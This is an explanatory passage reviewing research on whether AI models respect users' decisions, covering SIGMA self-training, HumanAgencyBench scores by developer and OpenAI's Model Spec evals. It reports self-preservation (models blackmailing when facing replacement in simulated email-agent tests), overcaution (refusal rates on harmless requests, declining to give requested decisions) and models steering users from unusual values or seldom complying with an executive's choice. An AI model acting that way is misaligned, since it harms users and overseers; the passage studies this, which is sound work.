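The wording of such documents can affect how a model behaves well beyond its training examples. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar et al., 2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own training exercises from a document of this kind and grades its own answers. The document adapts Claude's constitution and has chapters on being broadly safe, broadly ethical and genuinely helpful. The model trained only on single exchanges, but in simulated work as an email agent facing replacement, its rate of unethical actions such as blackmail fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. In a test of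 excessive caution, it refused 0.8% of harmless requests, compared with 1.2% before training. A document that balanced safety with helpfulness and explained its principles worked best. The tests mostly concern harm to other people, so they can't show whether the training would stop a model overriding a user for her own good.

### Do models leave decisions to users?

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 language models support users' agency, which they define as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six behaviours. OpenAI's o3 graded each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that a model behaved well in 60% of cases.

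In the test of whether models ask questions, each message left out something crucial. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored under 10% because they almost never asked. Newer models did much better, with GPT-5, GPT-5 (Thinking), Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scoring between 62.2% and 81.4%. An older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the message, even a request to be a helpful assistant.

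To test whether models leave important decisions to users, the researchers had the imaginary user ask the model to make a major life decision, say that she would act on its answer, and argue that it should decide, for instance because she was too stressed. Scores varied widely between developers:

| Developer | Average score for leaving important decisions to the user |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
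| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8% for o3 to 2.1% for the smaller version of GPT-4.1, with GPT-4.1 itself at 3.5%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do.

These low scores don't show that models override people, since the user had asked for a decision. A model scores high here by declining to give one, which is a mild form of open refusal. Raz's proviso offers some support for refusing, because quitting a job is the sort of choice people have reason to make themselves. But the user may have considered that and still want an answer. A recommendation with reasons would give her what she asked for and leave her able to reject it.

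Another of the six tests is closer to the question of overriding. The user had a strange but harmless priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and had to choose between satisfying it and gaining something conventional like money. A model scored well if it accepted her priority and helped her act on it. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%, but Anthropic's averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer. The models most willing to hand back a major decision were thus also the most likely to steer a user away from an unusual value. This steering is usually open advice, which Mill would allow, but the results suggest that a model can leave decisions to users and still push them toward conventional goals.

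The graders may share some of the models' assumptions about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's scores agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people's scores agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. The tests were in English and covered one exchange each, so users could not insist. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a question, and they don't want developers to treat the scores as targets.

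Every model named here is at least a year old. OpenAI has since begun testing its models against its Model Spec, using a set of scenarios described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The company reports broad improvement over time, though it notes that judging older models by newer policies slightly exaggerates the trend. The scenarios cover as much of the document as possible with a few examples for each part, so they are weak evidence of how models treat any one kind of choice. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its models still don't fully match the document.

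The later experiment with the executive who changed his mind about Alex did test explicit choices. GPT-5.5 always complied, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom did. But neither model could know whether the executive was making a mistake.
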